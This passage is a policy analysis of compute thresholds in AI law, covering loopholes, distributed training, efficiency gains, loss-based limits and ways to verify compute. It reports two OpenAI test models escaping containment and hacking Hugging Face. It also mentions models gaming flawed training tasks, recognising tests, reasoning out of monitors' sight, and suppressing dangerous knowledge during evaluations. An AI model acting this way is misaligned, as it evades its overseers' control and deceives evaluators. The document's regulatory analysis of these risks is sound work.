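The AI Act measures compute in floating-point operations, while SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can do some of the calculations in a neural network with integer arithmetic, which uses whole numbers. Read literally, the European threshold would not cover a model trained with integers. Heim and Koessler noticed this in 2024 and recommended that the EU refer to "operations" instead. The gap matters little in practice as long as most training uses floating-point numbers, but closing it would require changing only a few words.

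Developers can't lower their compute total under the EU's rule by training at lower precision, because the Commission counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If it multiplied operations by their number of bits, as the US export rules for chips do, a developer could halve its total by moving from 16 bits to 8, with little effect on the model. The US formula suits chips because it prevents a seller from choosing a convenient precision, but the EU's simpler count is harder to manipulate for training runs.

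Developers have more freedom in how they estimate the total. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30% around the reported figure. A developer that estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ without having to notify anyone. The Commission could instead require notice whenever the upper end of the margin passes the 10²⁵ threshold, which means at estimates above about 7.7 × 10²⁴. The disadvantage is that developers would then have to report some models that used less than 10²⁵.

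Repeated calculations can also make two totals reported in good faith differ. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6N to 8N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. The Commission lets developers leave out the repetition, so a run that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to the chips' records could correctly count as 0.9 × 10²⁵. An inspector would need to know this before concluding that the developer had understated its total.

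The rules on precision, error margins and repeated calculations are in guidelines that the Commission can revise without new legislation. The 10²⁵ figure and the reference to floating-point operations are in the AI Act itself. The Commission would need a more formal procedure to change the figure, and as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

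### Several cloud companies or countries

Splitting a project among cloud companies doesn't change the developer's obligations under either law, because both count all the compute used for a model, whatever its source. But each cloud company sees only part of the work. If a law required cloud companies to report customers with large training runs, and applied the threshold to each company's records separately, a customer could avoid being reported by staying below the threshold at every company.

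Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call splitting a training run to stay below a reporting threshold "compute structuring", by analogy with customers who split cash deposits. The parts can run one after another, each starting from the parameters the last one produced, or at the same time with regular exchanges between them. An amendment similar to the one for banks would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, and someone to combine the companies' records for each customer. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible if fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs and they share such records.

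Adding up the total compute works regardless of why a developer divided the work. A ban on structuring, which means dividing work to avoid a threshold, would be harder to enforce, because developers also have many ordinary reasons to divide their work, including a shortage of chips at any one provider.

The EU's law also covers models trained abroad if someone offers them on the European market. A foreign developer that supplies a model to another company can state clearly that the model is not for the EU market. If that company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the guidelines treat the company as the model's provider. The reporting duty therefore passes to a company that may know very little about the training. The Commission could require such a company to get the compute total from the developer before it sells the product.

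Heim and Koessler's argument does not apply to any of these divisions, because the developer uses the same total compute, gets much the same model, and changes only where the records are kept.

### Do large runs have to stay in one place?

Rules about clusters and attempts to find training from satellite images both work best if a large run needs one large site. Developers prefer a single site partly because the chips must exchange a lot of data during training. In the most common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, they combine their corrections to the model so that all the copies stay the same. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit corrections is 810 gigabytes.

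Data centres have connections of 400 gigabits per second or more (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). One such connection could send the 810 gigabytes in about 16 seconds, and a data centre has many working in parallel. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take 18 hours, and training requires many thousands of steps. Very large models have to be spread over many chips, which exchange results within each step. Keeping everything in one building also makes repairs easier.

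Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In early experiments, a method called DiLoCo cut communication by a factor of about 500 and gave results similar to those of ordinary training. Later versions continue training while the data are in transit. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so combining them wastes some of the work, and the waste generally grows with the number of copies.

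The public runs that used such methods over the internet have been much smaller than the leading ones. The early experiments that Seferis and Fist describe trained models of up to a billion parameters on only 32 H100s, about a thousandth of the number needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Covenant-72B, a model from 2026, has 72 billion parameters, so each trillion tokens of training takes about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 150 times less than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. It would have needed about 23 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections were not what held it back.

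Large companies may instead spread their training across sites to get around the limits of local power grids. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which Rahman summarises, concluded that linking several very large data centres for this purpose was technically feasible. It gave the example of 23 sites with a combined 10 gigawatts, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site would average about 435 megawatts. With GB200 chips, that is about five times the cluster threshold in the 2023 US executive order, so each site would be easy to find. A regulator that looked at one site at a time might still underestimate the size of the training run.

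Many small sites would be harder to find. Rahman's simulations suggest that training dispersed in this way could exceed the thresholds in existing laws, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Under the EU's or California's rules, the developer would have to count at least as much compute as for an equally good model trained at one site, and normally more, because dispersal wastes some of the work. But dispersal would make a cluster register less useful for checking whether developers have reported everything.

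The 2023 executive order's cluster threshold was particularly easy to avoid because it covered only machines in a single data centre. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal dropped that condition but kept a minimum connection speed, so it would still have missed sites linked by ordinary internet connections. A register could instead count all the chips that one owner or customer controls, wherever they are. But it would then include many companies that have large numbers of chips and never train a large model, and it would need reliable information about who controls each site.

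## Do compute thresholds still catch the most capable models, and what could replace them?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders usually overestimated the company's training compute and that some models had needed considerably less than that, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported.

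A developer could get a low figure by leaving out the later stages of training. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and "most" means its largest ones could still be above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the Opus 4 models are below the threshold, as Nesov now thinks likely, that estimate was at least three times too high.

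A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with the computing capacity that Anthropic uses. At 40% utilisation, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to the company at the end of 2025 could finish such a run in about two and a half days.

If any Claude model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under California's SB 53 and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But other duties, such as releasing a risk assessment, apply separately to each new frontier model. Anthropic would have had no such duties for most of the Claude models of 2026, though it could publish the same information voluntarily.

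### Anthropic's proposal and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers' models, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their data. Several Claude models were therefore probably trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

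McCandlish also argued that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although no California rule required it to, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

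The incident supports a lower threshold less than it first appears to. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to the severity of the harm as easily as to compute. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI asked for a different change to the law, which would extend it to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI has not published the compute of the two models, so outsiders can't tell whether a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered them. Even if it had, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

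### Drifting below a threshold without trying

Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the size of its models to avoid the law. It campaigned for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and announced that most of its models were below the current threshold of 10²⁶, which a company trying to stay below that threshold would be unlikely to do. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce the compute they need, and as their methods improve, some capable models end up below a fixed threshold as a side effect.

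Regulators can close most loopholes by counting compute that a rule leaves out. That remedy may not work when methods improve, because even an honest and complete total can be below the threshold.

Better methods also reduce what developers lose by deliberately avoiding a threshold. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer who cuts compute to avoid a rule gets a weaker model. But a developer who can build a leading model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives up very little by stopping there. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

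### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result, and their estimates vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated a gain of about six times a year.

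For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

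The table applies each rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

The lowest rate is probably too low for large models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and public recipes omit whatever companies keep secret. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs but much more in large ones. In its invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵.

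The future rate is even less certain. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without larger training runs. Whatever the rate, a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model every year.

### Reasoning training

Some of the gains come from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems at length. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%, and on a set of hard mathematics problems it rose from 50% to 95%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers. Epoch AI argues that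 using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better documented case. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, but added only about 20% to the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The total that would count toward a threshold rose from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU's threshold.

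Reasoning training will not remain a small share of a model's compute indefinitely, because developers have been scaling it up much faster than pretraining. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining. Reflection AI's Beam already used more chip-time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Once the later stages are that large, they add substantially to a model's total compute, and a rule that counts them will again cover some of the models that benefit from them.

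Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed-up was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects was the same change in training arriving later. If so, developers make these jumps at different times, and two companies' models trained with the same number of FLOP in the same year can have quite different capabilities.

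### Too many models and still not the right ones

Other researchers have worried that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). They expected the number of models added each year to grow as chips became cheaper and more companies could afford large runs.

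Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecast may be somewhat high, since forecasters rely on public estimates of training compute. It doesn't contradict the general trend. A threshold can cover a growing number of models and miss important ones at the same time, because developers differ in efficiency. Suppose training becomes three times more efficient each year, and two developers release models at the same time:

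| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Methods | Two years old | Current |
| Compute that the old methods would need for the same model (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Yes | No |

The rule covers A's model but not B's, even though B's is equivalent to one trained with almost five times as much compute. As more companies like A can afford such runs, the regulator gets more reports about models well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt A and leave B even further below it. Lowering it enough to cover B would also cover many more companies like A.

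### Is compute still a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. The filter costs little to apply and spares most small developers that examination.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds to work. She cites Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller ones, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. These two models differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the formula 6 × N × D, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10²³. That is still a fivefold drop in a year, which is consistent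 with the higher estimates of algorithmic progress.

Cohere develops and sells AI models, so it has an interest in lighter regulation. But a compute threshold exempts companies that train smaller models, and Hooker's proposal to update thresholds and combine compute with other measures of risk could bring more of those companies under the rules. Anyone can also check the argument by comparing the models, whatever Cohere's motives.

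Epoch AI's article is less dismissive. It lists further influences on capability that total training compute leaves out, such as the tools a model can use, and recommends better metrics and more testing. But it also notes that auditors can check compute after training and that compute is measured in the same unit for every company. Epoch AI expected the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. That may still be true of companies' total budgets, but Anthropic's disclosure makes it doubtful for individual training runs.

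How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what crossing it triggers. If a developer only has to send a short notice, covering a harmless model adds little burden, while a dangerous model below the threshold may never be examined. A threshold used as a first filter should therefore be low. The EU's threshold also triggers a presumption of systemic risk, along with testing and security duties that are expensive to impose on the wrong company. A law could instead require notices above a low compute threshold and use other evidence to decide who has heavier duties.

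### Lower and moving thresholds

Anthropic's proposal of 10²⁵ FLOP would make avoidance harder for leading developers. A developer whose model uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is already below 10²⁶, but would have to cut its compute about eightfold to get below 10²⁵. At the rates of algorithmic progress given above, that cut would set it back as much as giving up one to three years of improvements in training methods, which a developer trying to remain competitive could hardly accept. The proposal concerns large developers, so a start-up that crossed the lower threshold would not face the main duties.

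The improvement would be temporary. At the rates in the earlier table, it would take between 15 months and 3.6 years before developers could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models with 10²⁵ FLOP.

A legislature could instead let an agency change the threshold. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had the state's Government Operations Agency set thresholds by regulation from 2027. If the agency did nothing, the numbers in the law would have remained in force. That fallback is useful because a delay would otherwise leave no threshold.

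An agency would first have to decide whether the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger, or rise as the largest runs grow, to keep covering only the leading developers. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold of the second kind, set at one-tenth of the largest run to date, would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year.

A regulator could manage such a rule, but it would worsen the problem of efficient developers. If one company completed a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and a company could raise the threshold for all other models, including its own, by reporting an inflated total.

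A falling threshold requires an official rate of progress, and companies would lobby over that rate. After two years, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ at Patel and Han's rate and 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the highest rate in the table. The agency could limit disputes by publishing its method in advance and testing whether models just below the threshold are weaker than those above it.

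### Triggers based on the company

A law can also apply to companies instead of models. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures of a developer's size, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, $1 billion raised for AI development, and 500 employees in AI research, safety or deployment. It also lists training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, a number that a commission could adjust. A separate condition concerns the capabilities of the company's systems.

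A threshold based on research spending would remain more reliable than one based on training compute as methods improve. Final training runs accounted for only 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. A company that needs less compute for its final run is likely to spend the savings on more experiments, so its total spending need not fall. A company-wide threshold also gives companies no reason to split a model's training into stages or move capability between models, because the duties would cover all of a company's models.

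Companies could still influence the number. The same chips serve customers and run experiments, so accountants have some freedom in deciding which costs count as research. A company could also place its research in a separate subsidiary, or receive computing capacity from an investor at a low price. The behavior of French firms near the 50-employee limit suggests that some companies would try this. A law could make it harder by combining affiliates' spending, valuing donated computing at market prices, and covering any company that meets one of several measures. Company accounts also have an advantage over a compute total that only the developer has calculated, because auditors already examine them for other purposes.

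The larger weakness is that a small company can build a dangerous model, particularly if it starts from one that someone else has released. SB 53's legislative findings, as reproduced in AGORA, state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. A trigger based on spending would also cover some big companies whose AI does nothing unusual, which may be why the proposed initiative adds a condition on capabilities.

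Some measures track the risks that concern regulators more directly than compute does, but are harder to write into law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. A company can define "research carried out by AI" in many ways, and outsiders would struggle to challenge its definition. The evaluation organisation METR assessed AI's contribution to research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). To enforce a legal duty based on such measures, a regulator would need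 access to the unredacted evidence.

### Designation by a regulator

The European Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. The AI Act lets it consider the model's size, data, test results and reach, and presumes high reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. Designation suits a model like developer B's, whose capabilities are well known even though its compute is modest. Governments can also act against particular models without a compute threshold. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

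A developer can't escape designation by lowering a published number, but it controls much of the information the decision depends on. It can delay releasing test results, limit access to a model, or use its best model only internally. The regulator can designate only models it knows about, and designation after release comes too late for incidents that happen during testing, as at Hugging Face. Designation also gives companies less certainty than a numerical threshold does, and gives officials more opportunity to favour one company over another. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would help with those problems, but the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit could not easily take on the extra work.

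Compute thresholds may come to matter less in California. A report the state released in November recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If every company had some duties, misjudging whether one model crosses a threshold would matter less. Some of the burden would fall on small companies that compute thresholds now exempt, and its size would depend on how demanding the baseline was.

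### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed basing limits on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Loss measures this as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, so better predictions give a lower loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

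Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should share this measure and use it in common safety standards. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68–0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

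The limit might bind soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At 0.156 a year, getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months, and getting to 0.68 would take four.

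Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a threshold when training methods improve, because a developer that needs less compute to reach a loss of 0.70 still crosses a limit of 0.70. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they could detect a more powerful model earlier than they would with most tests.

But loss per token is not yet comparable between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if both companies used the same text, but each currently tests its models on its own data.

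Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), accepts loss as a good research tool but objects to using it as a limit. Loss measured after pretraining doesn't change when reinforcement learning makes the model more capable. The table shows the losses, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them. Only losses from the same company are comparable.

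| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability but no maximum. The mismatch between loss and capability is smaller in newer models. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but a slightly lower capability score.

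Kaplan also expects developers to game a loss limit, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a developer could make ordinary technical choices that leave that loss higher without harming the final product. A rule could specify the test text and how developers measure loss, but it could hardly dictate every detail of pretraining.

Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A flaw in one of the thousands of tasks used for that training can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan acknowledges that this is thin evidence. The largest model,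 Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave worse outside tests. Stronger base models may also do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it, which is one of OpenAI's main worries. Anthropic's figures don't show whether this is a greater danger than heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models.

### Tests of capability

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after all training is complete: a general capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and it captures improvements whether they come from data, compute or reinforcement learning.

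Heim and Koessler warned that a developer could lower a model's result on one test with little effect on what the model can do. Kaplan argues that a developer could lower a broad capability score only by making its product worse or by lying, which auditors have a chance of detecting. Both claims are probably right for the kind of test they describe. Customers pay for coding and mathematics, so a developer that deliberately weakened those skills would lose revenue. But few customers would miss a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a developer could suppress that knowledge for a test while leaving it recoverable by further training. A regulator concerned about such dangers therefore can't rely on a broad capability score.

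Test conditions affect the result even when nobody is cheating. Anthropic scored Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the two companies' scores are not strictly comparable. Scores also depend on how much compute a model can use for each answer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they get more compute per task than they had during training. A model could stay below a danger level in a test with a modest compute budget and exceed it for a customer who uses a hundred times more compute. Regulators could require tests at several budgets and check whether scores are still rising at the highest one, but this would become costly for long tasks.

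Tests also come later than compute estimates, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. A regulator needs advance notice of training runs to arrange testing from their early stages. A threshold based on planned compute can still provide that notice if it is low enough to include efficient developers.

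## How could training compute be checked without relying on the developer's word?

Every compute threshold in current law relies on a number that the developer calculates. To check it, a regulator needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. Confirming a reported total is easier than finding an unreported run, because a developer that reports has already said which model it trained, when, and on which chips. To find a run that nobody reported, the regulator needs information about every group of chips that could have carried it out.

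The difficulty also depends on who is hiding the run. A company can falsify its own records, but it normally doesn't control its cloud provider or chipmaker. A government might control the records, the cloud provider and the chipmaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how ready they are. Most of those that work today suit a regulator dealing with companies, while several that a treaty between rival countries would need most still require years of research.

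### What do cloud companies already know?

A cloud company has to record which chips a customer used, and for how long, to bill them. Seferis and Fist note that cloud companies also monitor energy use, traffic between machines, and the amount of data entering and leaving. Some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. They can collect all of this without reading the customer's code or data.

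A bill for chip time can sometimes rule out a large training run, but it can't confirm one. One million H100-hours could supply at most 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the chip's full 8-bit speed, so a customer with no other chips could not have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Seventy million H100-hours would be enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, but the customer might have used them for many small runs or a busy chatbot.

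Using these records would cost little because the companies already keep them, and Ansari rates the method as ready. Its main weakness is that it provides no independent check on developers that own their data centres. Google, for instance, would be reporting on its own AI laboratory.

The regulator also needs to know who the customer is. Banks follow "know-your-customer" rules. Cloud companies already hold their customers' names, billing addresses and payment details, and stricter rules would make them also find out who owns each customer and why it wants the chips. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a threshold.

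A customer can split a project among providers so that none of them sees a reportable total. Seferis and Fist therefore propose that providers report large jobs to a central body that adds them up. They don't expect to stop every violation. They assume a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, so they count detection as a success if avoiding it would take three years or more. They conclude that detection is probably feasible, based on assumptions about what providers can record and share rather than a trial with real customers.

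Customers may object that the reports reveal how large their next model will be. Providers could reveal less by reporting only large jobs and using codes instead of names, though the regulator would need to identify a customer once its total compute crossed the threshold. Provider records are good evidence about companies but weak evidence about states, because a government could order its own cloud companies to send false reports.

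### Can anyone tell training from other work?

Software can often detect AI training from how a chip behaves. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the customers in that test weren't trying to hide anything.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) also tested whether disguised training could be detected. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then improved the classifier to catch them. Collecting the readings slows the chip very little and doesn't reveal the customer's code or data.

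A cloud customer can't alter the provider's readings, but an owner that controls the whole machine could falsify its readings, so an inspector would need a separate sensor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole site. A large training run makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm because, about once a second, the chips calculate together and then exchange results.

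| Study | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% of training caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught over a day | Simulated data |

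The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. In small-scale training, the one that worked best against the site meter required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If the lower figure held for the $126 million run in the earlier example, hiding it would cost another $117 million. A company might prefer to file the report, but a government that wanted secrecy for military reasons might pay.

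False alarms are a problem even with an accurate classifier, because most jobs aren't training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300. The provider could check the largest flagged jobs first, since small ones can't exceed a reporting threshold.

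A classifier that recognises training doesn't measure how much compute the training used. It could also correctly label chips as doing inference when they generate attempts for reinforcement learning, even though that work probably counts towards the EU's training compute threshold.

Outside sensors raise security concerns too. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models. Their probe took ten million readings a second, whereas Kimpson and colleagues needed only two a second, so their method would presumably expose far less. A site meter is also much cheaper than a probe on every chip. But other workloads with a regular rhythm can trigger a false detection, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre.

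### Inspectors, accounts and employees

An inspector can count a site's chips and see how they are connected, which satellite images can't show. Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

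Inspections take a lot of staff time, and the owner may worry about spying or sabotage. Nuclear inspectors have escorts for this reason, and the same could work in a data centre. A regulator can require a company to admit inspectors, but a foreign state has to consent. An inspection also shows only what the chips could do, not what they have been used for.

Auditors could compare a developer's spending on chips, cloud services and electricity with the work it reports. Large companies already pay for audits, so the extra cost should be modest, and auditors are used to keeping commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which an auditor would have good reason to question. But accounts don't show how many operations a training run used, and a company can forge documents. Audits are even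 weaker against a state, which can pay for a secret project from other budgets.

Employees may know what the accounts leave out. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, by Baker and colleagues' count, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Builders and suppliers may know about a secret data centre. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines they help secure, and awarded them $600 million in 2023. At the same rates, a €15 million fine under the EU's AI Act would earn a whistleblower €1.5–4.5 million.

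Rewards can encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay informants only after independent confirmation. The developer and regulator could agree in advance what employees may disclose, to protect trade secrets. All relevant staff could make regular, equally long visits to the regulator's office so that an informant wouldn't stand out.

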